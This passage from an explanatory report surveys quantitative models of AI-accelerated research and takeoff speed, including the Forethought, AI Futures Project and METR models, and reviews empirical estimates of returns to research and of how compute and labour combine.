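Imagine that a lucky discovery puts a company slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. If R is below 1, this lead shrinks over time. If R is above 1, it grows, at a rate s that satisfies

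s + vσ = vσ · R · e^(−sτ)

where v is the current pace of progress, so vσ is how fast research is getting harder per year. Just above R = 1, the rate s is just above zero. A company can therefore cross the threshold with no visible break in its progress. Even well above the threshold, the lead may grow too slowly for anyone to notice. With R fixed at 1.5, it takes this long to double:

| vσ, per year | Six-month delay | Three-month delay |
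|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 17.7 years | 17.2 years |
| 1 | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 12 months | 7 months |
| Limit as vσ grows | 10 months | 5 months |

The last row comes from dividing the equation by vσ and letting vσ become very large. The first term then vanishes and s tends to (ln R)/τ. In this limit, the lead is multiplied by R once per delay, so at R = 1.5 it doubles in 1.7 delays. The limit applies when the delay is long compared with 1/(vσ), the time scale on which research gets harder. All these figures are calculated with R and the pace held constant, which would hardly be realistic for 18 years.

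In this model, compute and spending raise only the pace, v, which appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out of R. Closure, recursive gain and hardness do affect R. At R = 1.5, reducing closure by more than a third brings R below 1 at any pace. Burtsev allows that extra compute may also increase closure, strengthen the gain or shorten the delay. When several developers share improvements, the group can pass the threshold even if no single developer has.

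The table also suggests that limiting research compute, which reduces the pace of research, is the better way to slow amplification early on, and that lengthening the development cycle is better once research has sped up. In the top row, with a six-month delay, halving the pace lengthens the doubling time from about 18 years to 34, while extending the delay to a year adds only about one year. At a vσ of 10, halving the pace lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to 14, while extending the delay to a year lengthens it to more than 22 months.

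### What the reference scenarios add

Burtsev runs the model on a capability scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the current research paradigm. AI with broad human-level competence (AGI) sits at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The delay is six months. Half of the potential gain gets through at the start, rising towards all of it along the curve χ = 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), where x is capability, and hardness is 2/(1 − x). Without feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years, a pace chosen to match expert surveys with median dates around 2050. Only the gain a differs between runs:

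| Gain a | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, R never comes near 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a gain of 3, R is above 1 only between capability levels of about 0.11 and 0.30. Someone who waited until AGI to measure R would find it below 1, although feedback had already brought AGI forward by 11 years. The run with a gain of 6 starts with R at 1.5, but its initial pace is the slow one in the top row of the earlier table, so its first years would look ordinary.

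The last run goes from AGI to superintelligence in 0.45 years, less than the six-month delay. In the model's equation, the feedback throughout that period therefore comes from systems that were not yet AGI. Barring the new AGI from research would come too late to affect the transition to superintelligence. Only an intervention in research already under way, such as shutting off its compute, could still affect it.

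A shortage of physical capacity can also delay superintelligence. In another version of the model, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and effective capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year. If capacity is twice what AGI needs when the software reaches AGI, then in the run with a gain of 3, the hardware for superintelligence arrives nearly four years after the software. The hardware limit doesn't change R at a given level of capability, so the software can keep improving during that time.

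Burtsev chose the gains, the closure curve and the hardness to produce different kinds of outcome, and nobody has measured them directly yet. The fall in R near the top of the scale also follows from fixing the limit at 1. A new architecture could move that limit and start another period of amplification.

### Preventing a singularity is not a speed limit

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose controls that would provably keep capability from going to infinity. An operator would monitor power, bandwidth and benchmark scores, and could respond by capping power, slowing jobs or holding a system at an evaluation gate. Their central safety theorem says that capability I stays finite at every date if some policy keeps its growth below a function a(I) for which

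∫ dI / a(I) = ∞

This is the same integral test that separates A log A from a curve with an asymptote. The theorem is correct, but it permits very fast growth. The function a(I) = kI passes the test for any k, however large. If capability doubled every week and a safety review took three months, the system would be about 8,000 times as capable by the end of the review, and the certificate would still be valid. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this in one of their case studies, where capability "can grow faster than any fixed exponential yet remains nonsingular".

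The individual controls are also weaker than they look. A fixed power cap guarantees that capability stays finite only if software feedback is no stronger than roughly proportional. If it is stronger, capability can go to infinity in the framework's equations even with all resources frozen. The theorem covers this case by assuming a policy that holds growth down, but the paper doesn't detail how to design one.

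Another problem is that capability can't go to infinity on the scale Jafari and colleagues use, with or without controls. They measure how far a model's errors have fallen towards an irreducible minimum on each task. If errors start at twice the minimum, the score can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If Ord is right that the generation time has a minimum, capability can't go to infinity on any other scale either, and a regulator would learn little from the certificate.

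The same controls might do more good if they targeted the generation time instead. An evaluation gate could hold each new system for a fixed period before it joins the research, which is the idea behind proposed waiting periods between models. This would set a minimum generation time and give reviewers a known interval to work in, but it would not limit how much changes from one system to the next. In the example of six-monthly updates, the tenth update multiplied the stock by more than 600,000, so a waiting period would also need a limit on the size of each step.

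## Simulations of the takeoff period

If λ, β and the generation time are fixed, a few lines of algebra show where a curve leads. But they will change during takeoff as people hand over one kind of task after another to AI, new chips arrive, and the easy ideas run out. Researchers therefore use a computer to calculate the path in small steps.

### How a simulation runs

The main models differ in detail but share a routine:

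1. Set a starting state: the efficiency of current algorithms, the company's chips and staff, and the share of research that AI can do.
2. Work out how much research effort these supply over a short interval.
3. Use a research equation such as Jones's to turn that effort into a gain in algorithmic efficiency.
4. Multiply efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, the usual stand-in for capability, and read off how much more of the research AI can now do.
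5. Move the clock forward and go back to step 2.

Each run of the routine produces one possible history. Since nobody knows the right inputs, the modeller gives each one a probability distribution, draws a set of values at random, runs the routine, and repeats this thousands of times. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo simulation. If superintelligence arrives within a year in a quarter of the runs, the modeller reports a 25 percent chance. That percentage reflects the modeller's uncertainty about the inputs, but not about whether the equations are right.

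### Davidson's 2023 model and GATE

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, modeled how long AI would take to get from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to automating all of them. Davidson's best guess was that training the AI at the end of this period would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the AI at the start. If people alone drove progress, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.2 per year, and the increase would take eight years.

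Epoch AI programmed the full model and describes it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In this model, AI speeds up software research, chip design and the economy along the way. Takeoff lasts about five years with best-guess inputs, but the median across runs with randomly drawn inputs is about three years, with a tenth of runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. One reason for the difference is that the random runs exclude combinations of inputs that can't occur together. For example, if human-level AI is easy to train, the gap between it and today's systems can't be enormous. Excluding such combinations makes the typical gap smaller.

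Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) took a similar approach. It also tracks how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that newer models leave this out. Davidson's model and GATE both based their estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI on the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating his 2023 model moves its date for human-level AI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Neither model's developers claim that it describes well the period after AI research is fully automated, which later work concentrates on.

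### A software explosion on fixed chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, begins at the moment when AI takes over all of AI research inside one company. Compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses for safety checks. The model uses Jones's equation but splits research effort into thinking and experiments:

dS/dt = a · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ · S^(1−β)

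S is the level of software, L is cognitive labour, C is experiment compute, and *a* is a constant. L rises in proportion to S. The exponent α sets how much cognitive labour matters relative to experiments. Because cognitive labour grows while experiment compute stays fixed, the return to research becomes r = λα/β. The median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2. If experiments needed no compute, the same λ and β would give an r of 2.4.

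One of the three inputs that matter most is the initial speed-up when full automation arrives. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In the equation, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The second factor is larger because faster thinking doesn't cause duplicated effort. Together they make progress 15 times as fast. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Forethought settled on a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

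The return to research ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. Its median of 1.2 comes from an estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software, after five adjustments that at one point raised it to 4.

The remaining input is the distance to the limit, or how far software can improve before no better algorithm exists. Forethought estimates this at 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, which is a factor of between 1 million and 10 quadrillion in effective compute. Matching the efficiency of human learning might account for a factor of 10,000 of this. Human learning could itself be far more efficient, because a brain sees little data for its number of connections, and much of that data has nothing to do with AI research. Forethought says this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. In the model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit.

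Software has recently doubled about every three months by Forethought's measure, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. Each later doubling time is the previous one multiplied by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p = λα, or 0.3. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so a limit 11 years away allows 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings. Here is a run with every input at its median:

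| Doublings so far | Months elapsed | r | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.06 | 8.9 days |
| 15 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 8.6 days |
| 20 | 6.1 | 0.93 | 8.9 days |
| 30 | 9.4 | 0.79 | 12 days |
| 40 | 15 | 0.65 | 27 days |
| 50 | 32 | 0.52 | 113 days |

Although r starts above 1, progress accelerates only mildly, and for less than five months. After a year, software has doubled about 35 times, compared with 32 if the doubling time had stayed at 11.4 days. Nearly all the extra progress comes from the initial jump, so in a run like this it is more important to watch for that jump than for doubling times to shrink afterward. By the fiftieth doubling, research is slower than it was before automation.

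Those 35 doublings equal nearly nine years of earlier software progress, or about four and a half years of AI progress from all sources. Across all the random runs, Forethought finds a 57 percent chance of at least three years of progress in one year and an 18 percent chance of at least ten. The chances of the same amounts of progress in four months are 41 and 12 percent. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, by contrast, doubt that a software explosion would go beyond one tenfold improvement in algorithms.

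Some of these results follow from the choice of ranges. Forethought draws r from a log-uniform distribution, in which a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. With a range from 0.4 to 3.6, 58 percent of the draws are above 1. The headline finding that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate after the initial jump is therefore an assumption that the simulation doesn't test. In a variant that models the gradual approach to full automation, the median r is 1.7, and the same calculation puts 74 percent of the draws above 1. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent. Adding the time needed to retrain models changes the results by only one or two percentage points.

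### Which input matters most

Forethought varies the inputs one at a time but doesn't rank them. Setting each one to the ends of its range in the published equations, with the others at their medians, gives roughly these amounts of progress in the first year:

| Input | Range | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 to 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
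| Distance to the limit | 6 to 16 years | 3.4 to 5.2 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 to 4.6 |

The return to research, r, matters most. When r is 3.6, software covers nine-tenths of the distance to its limit in under three months and reaches the limit within the year. The distance to the limit then determines the total progress, though it makes little difference in the median run.

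The small effect of p is also misleading, because the formula for doubling times multiplies p by 1/r − 1, which is close to zero when r is near 1. With r at 3.6, raising p from 0.15 to 0.6 cuts the time needed for ten years of progress from about six months to six weeks. Changing one input at a time can therefore make an input look unimportant because of the values chosen for the others.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

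The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took a different approach in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* divides takeoff into gaps between milestones, from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each gap, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI, then how much AI would speed them up. For example, a gap that would take people ten years takes six months if AI speeds up research twentyfold. In the simulation, the speed-up rises gradually between milestones. With median inputs, each doubling of the speed-up takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

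In December 2025, the group replaced this with a single model covering both the dates of the milestones and the speed of takeoff. The AI Futures Project defines the milestones roughly as follows:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do all of AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
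| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best and the median professional |

The model uses an S-shaped curve to represent progress towards the Automated Coder, relating effective compute to the share of coding tasks AI can do. The curve levels off at 105 percent so that it passes 100 percent at a finite level of compute. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the last few that humans still do can become a bottleneck. Coders working in parallel also hinder one another. Their combined contribution grows with their number raised to a power of about 0.5, so a hundred times as many coders contribute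 only about ten times as much.

Coding and experiment compute then together determine how many experiments the company can run. Faster coding helps less as experiments use up the available compute. The developers are very unsure where this bottleneck lies, and the model's 90 percent range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to about 200 times.

The model calculates research effort by multiplying the experiments the company runs by its taste, or skill in choosing them. The December version assigns the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. As effective compute grows, AI taste rises along this scale and past its top. AI systems first replace the researchers with the worst taste, which raises the company's average only slowly. Later, everyone relies on the AI's taste. A version of Jones's equation converts research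 effort into algorithmic efficiency, and the next step begins.

### When better judgement is enough

Once AI does all the research, progress could keep accelerating through better taste alone, without more chips or faster coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Whether it happens depends on a balance like the one between λ and β. If every doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by 2^m and makes further improvement 2^β times harder, progress accelerates when m exceeds β. Each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research then takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. With the median values of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, each doubling takes about 20 percent longer.

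In 38 percent of the runs, m is larger than β and the doublings get faster. Forethought's corresponding figure was about 60 percent, although both models use nearly the same research equation. The figures differ partly because Forethought converts every gain in capability into an equivalent number of extra parallel workers. The AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste, and Forethought itself calls the conversion speculative. When Forethought counts only reductions in the cost of running models, it still finds an r between about 1 and 2.

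A run without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence, because the company's number of chips keeps growing. In the December 2025 version, using the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the developers, 26 percent of runs go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 43 percent within three years. The median run takes about five years. The slower runs need more compute to reach superintelligence, so limiting the supply of chips could make a large difference in those runs.

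Lifland adjusted the model's result to reach a faster forecast, with a 30 percent chance of superintelligence within one year and a 60 percent chance within three. He did so mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy, and because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

### Where the developers disagree

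By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had updated its model to include the time needed to train each new leading AI system, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his median estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Two other developers, Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo, put it at 2.69 and 3. Kokotajlo's estimate is 30 percent above Lifland's, though they use the same model. That difference is about as large as the 27 percent increase in m that the December median case would have needed to produce a different kind of takeoff, a taste-only singularity.

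They also adjust the results differently. Halstead randomly gave each run a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, to allow for faster chip production. Each run also had a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for delays that nobody has thought to model, as was the case with retraining until recently. Kokotajlo doubts that runs with an early Automated Coder should also tend to have fast takeoffs, as they do in the December model. If AI research takes longer to automate, the world will have accumulated more chips by then, which could make the takeoff faster.

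All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they describe what happens if nobody intervenes. The developers explicitly adopted this assumption in August, after finding that some of them had already been making it while the documentation implied the opposite.

### Criticism of the equations and the guesses

Thomas Kwa of METR objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to understand and easy to fit to noise. One parameter sets whether each doubling of an AI's time horizon is easier than the one before, and changing it could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Time horizon is METR's own measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Kwa thinks it is too poorly defined to settle whether doublings get easier.

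The developers largely accepted the point about time horizon. In August, the AI Futures Project wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses" and added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo's version of the programmer method starts from a twofold speed-up. The part above 1 doubles every five months, and the Automated Coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20. That part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If the speed-up today were only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, reaching 20 would take almost four years.

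All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The developers also agree that the number of parameters demands a lot of trust, but say that five of them have most of the effect. Anyone can change those five on the model's website.

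Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up. AI never automates all of AI research, no task can substitute for another, and taste isn't a separate skill. The equation is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

where f is the share of research tasks AI can do, L is human labour, and α and ζ (zeta) are the exponents on labour and compute. At f = 0.99, people concentrate on the last hundredth of the tasks, so labour counts a hundredfold. With α at 0.2, which is within METR's range, that raises research output only 2.5 times, and growth in compute contributes more. The median run still reaches 99 percent automation in 2032, and most runs make algorithms at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035. Very fast progress therefore doesn't depend on the boldest assumptions in the AI Futures Model. Kwa doesn't use this model to predict the rest of takeoff,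 where superhuman taste could make progress much faster.

The two groups also disagree about how compute and labour combine. Kwa's formula, like Forethought's, lets more of one make up for any shortage of the other. Lifland rejected this form because it implies that a fixed staff with infinite compute would make infinite progress. Kwa replied that this isn't so implausible, since with unlimited compute a company might build superintelligence within weeks and then find algorithms that would otherwise take humans billions of years. Kwa also argued that the choice of formula has little effect on the results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant period. That seems right for predicting when automation arrives, but the argument is less reassuring for the fastest takeoffs, where Kwa notes that the ratio matters most.

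Research taste raises a harder problem because the model extends the human scale to an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher. This makes the AI's experiments about 50 times as valuable, and nobody knows whether such valuable experiments exist. The developers reply that the model includes an upper limit on taste, and that answers from 12 people they surveyed fit the assumed curve within the human range. But 12 opinions about human researchers are weak evidence about AIs far beyond that range. This part of the curve largely determines how long takeoff lasts, so experiments on AI's research taste would probably improve the model more than further work on the coding stage.

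### What a sensitivity analysis can show

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when an input changes. In the AI Futures Model, the length of takeoff is most sensitive to the taste slope. In METR's model, the date of 99 percent automation is most sensitive to β and to how much extra capability it takes to automate more tasks. The analysis shows which unknowns are worth measuring. But no government can decide how many good ideas are left to find, and a company has only limited influence over how quickly bigger models acquire judgement. Such parameters fail the second test for a control point, which is that people can change it. They could still be useful warning signs if someone measured them early.

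The effect of one assumption also depends on the others. METR found that the relative weight of labour and compute hardly affects the dates its model predicts, because both grow quickly in every run. The weights would matter a good deal if chips were limited. Compute in the model grows 2.6-fold a year at first, and losing one year of that growth would reduce research output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, depending on which weights in METR's range are used.

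Varying a model's inputs can't reveal a mistake in its equations. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 models, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder, using median inputs, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from new parameter values and slower growth in chips and staff. Another two came from giving early automation a smaller effect, partly by correcting an assumption that software doesn't get harder to improve, and one from including experiment compute. Varying the old models' inputs would not have exposed the mistaken assumption or the missing compute. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then reported a surprise in the other direction. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration METR estimated that November.

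A sensitivity analysis may leave out the quantities that people could most easily change. Forethought's model holds compute fixed, so its published results don't show the effect of a cut, but that effect can be calculated from its equation. With median values, removing 90 percent of experiment compute halves the pace of research. Also removing 90 percent of the compute that runs the AI researchers reduces the pace to a quarter of its original level, equivalent to lowering the initial speed-up from 8 to 2. The first year then brings about 1.1 years of AI progress instead of 4.4, although r is still 1.2.

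## What the data say about the parameters

The return to research, r, mattered more than any other input in Forethought's simulation of a software explosion, where it ranged from 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it from how fast software has improved and how much effort went into improving it, and the records of both are poor.

### Return to research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency quadruples every year while effort doubles, r is 2. This works when both have grown steadily for a long time, because the ratio then equals λ/β. Otherwise the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if a company's software improves over five years while its research staff stays the same size, effort growth is zero and the ratio is infinite, whatever λ and β are.

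Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared this shortcut with statistical fits of Jones's equation in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its ratings show how much less computing each version needs to play equally well, and its developers keep a public log of the tests they run. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. The full fit gives 0.83, which is below the threshold. For four other fields, the researchers had little more than an average rate of improvement, which they combined with the number of people publishing on the subject.

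| Field | Shortcut | Fitted r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The last column gives 90 percent intervals, and only the one for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. Even for chess, the data can't rule out an r of 1. The other four fields have only one data point each, so nobody can check whether Jones's equation fits them.

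A long record doesn't always help either. Erdil and colleagues had 66 years of data on the US economy, but research effort and productivity rose so closely together that the data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They couldn't reject the possibility that research effort had no effect. Uncertainty about λ is a problem for AI because λ affects how sharply progress accelerates, even when r is known.

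*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added language models. When effort was measured by the number of published papers, its central estimates of r for three fields of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest was for language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculated that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

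Ho and Whitfill also used OpenAI's staff and compute to measure research effort. By that measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while efficiency tripled, so r is just under 1. Neither measure covers all the relevant research. Papers on language processing leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a way of linking a network's layers that came largely from computer vision. OpenAI's staff and compute don't include the academic work the company draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

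### How fast efficiency rises

Estimates of efficiency growth also differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list three, which show yearly growth by factors of 3, 3.5 and 10. The lowest covers only pretraining, and the others are meant to cover all of training. If research effort triples every year, the three estimates imply r values of 1, 1.1 and 2.1.

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its author, Anson Ho, gives an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 and says his guess might change from day to day. If effort still triples, that interval corresponds to an r between 0.6 and 3.6, almost the whole range in Forethought's simulation.

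One way to estimate yearly progress is to pick a level of capability and track the least training compute a model needs to reach it. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so the trend is often based on only a few models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, training would become 244 million times as efficient. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once, which requires assumptions about how companies differ. Ho's own earlier model assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the model's estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high.

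It is also unclear what these estimates measure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress implies a million-fold gain between them, yet their designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the gain. Some of that data comes from larger models, through a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if researchers leave out the compute used to train the larger model, as they usually do. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but it doesn't by itself produce a system better than the one it copies, so it contributes less to the feedback loop than its measured size suggests.

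### Whether labour can replace experiment compute

Even a high r may not be enough if AI researchers need more experiments than their chips can run. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1 or above, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but below 1 there is a ceiling on the speed-up that extra labour can bring. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* in effect uses a value of 0.83, which is why unlimited AI labour gives only a thirtyfold speed-up. With the same equal weights on labour and compute, a value of 0.89 would raise the ceiling to about 300-fold, and a value of zero would mean no speed-up at all.

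Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and they measured how strongly the companies shifted towards it. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

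An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. The elasticity is then 2. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown a thousandfold. A full-scale experiment then costs 100 times as much as before relative to wages, and each researcher can run a tenth as many. Measured in full-scale experiments instead of compute, the elasticity is 0.5. Which measure is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

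The data can't settle that question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of full-scale experiments per company never changes in their data, even though the second version depends on that number. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit is weak evidence for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

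The first version's estimate of 2.58 is also less robust than it appears. Restricting the data to 2020 and later lowers it to 1.49, and pricing compute differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the 0.89 result as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1 and the original estimate is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill also consider the case in between, where the elasticity is exactly 1. They then multiply r by labour's share of research spending, which they put at about a third. This lowers the estimates from a range of 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Forethought's simulation used a share of one half. With a third, its median r would have been 0.8 instead of 1.2, and the median run would have slowed down from the start.

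Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now help more than further statistical analysis of old data. They propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. If groups with a tenth of the compute did almost as well, compute for experiments would not be much of a bottleneck. The budgets would be random because companies with the most compute also tend to attract the best researchers, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate in historical data. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, though few organisations could afford the largest of those tests.

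Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper substitute: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If the answers were 10 percent, 10 percent and 80 percent, researchers and compute would be strong complements, since doubling either alone would help little. The last answer would also imply a λ of about 0.85, because doubling both inputs doubles research effort and 2^0.85 is about 1.8.

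METR directly tested how far AI labour gets by itself by having AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People working on the same problem needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. This was one narrow task, and newer agents may get further before their progress stalls.

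### Gains that depend on scale

Estimates of r usually credit research with whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the discoveries behind that improvement. An earlier study had found that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed newer components from a small model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer used in today's language models, made training 7.9 times as efficient.

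They then trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, the advantage reaches 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400, most of it from the first two changes, whose value depends on scale.

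A company that discovered nothing after the transformer could therefore still have seemed to make rapid algorithmic progress just by buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but shows no improvement relative to ordinary transformers.

This matters for r because a software explosion takes place on fixed chips. Suppose compute had been at its 2023 level all along. By these figures, the transformer would have made training 352 times as efficient in 2017, and the other changes would have added a factor of about ten. If all the other changes came in the following six years, efficiency would have grown less than 1.5-fold a year, before counting better data. An r estimated while compute was growing quickly is probably too high for when compute stops growing. We can't tell from the trend whether millions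 of AI researchers would soon find something else as good as the transformer. If large gains do need scale, limits on chips would also slow software progress, and compute would be a stronger control point than Jones's equation implies.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. The totals would change a good deal if the LSTM's compute needs grew at a different rate. However, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the designs by 25 percent. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, where much recent progress has come from.

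### A rough test of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues put the available numbers into a rearranged form of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional rise in research productivity when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The 6.5 comes from comparing ECI scores with training compute, and means that 1 percent more compute adds 0.065 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 percent more efficiency does the same. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The condition then holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

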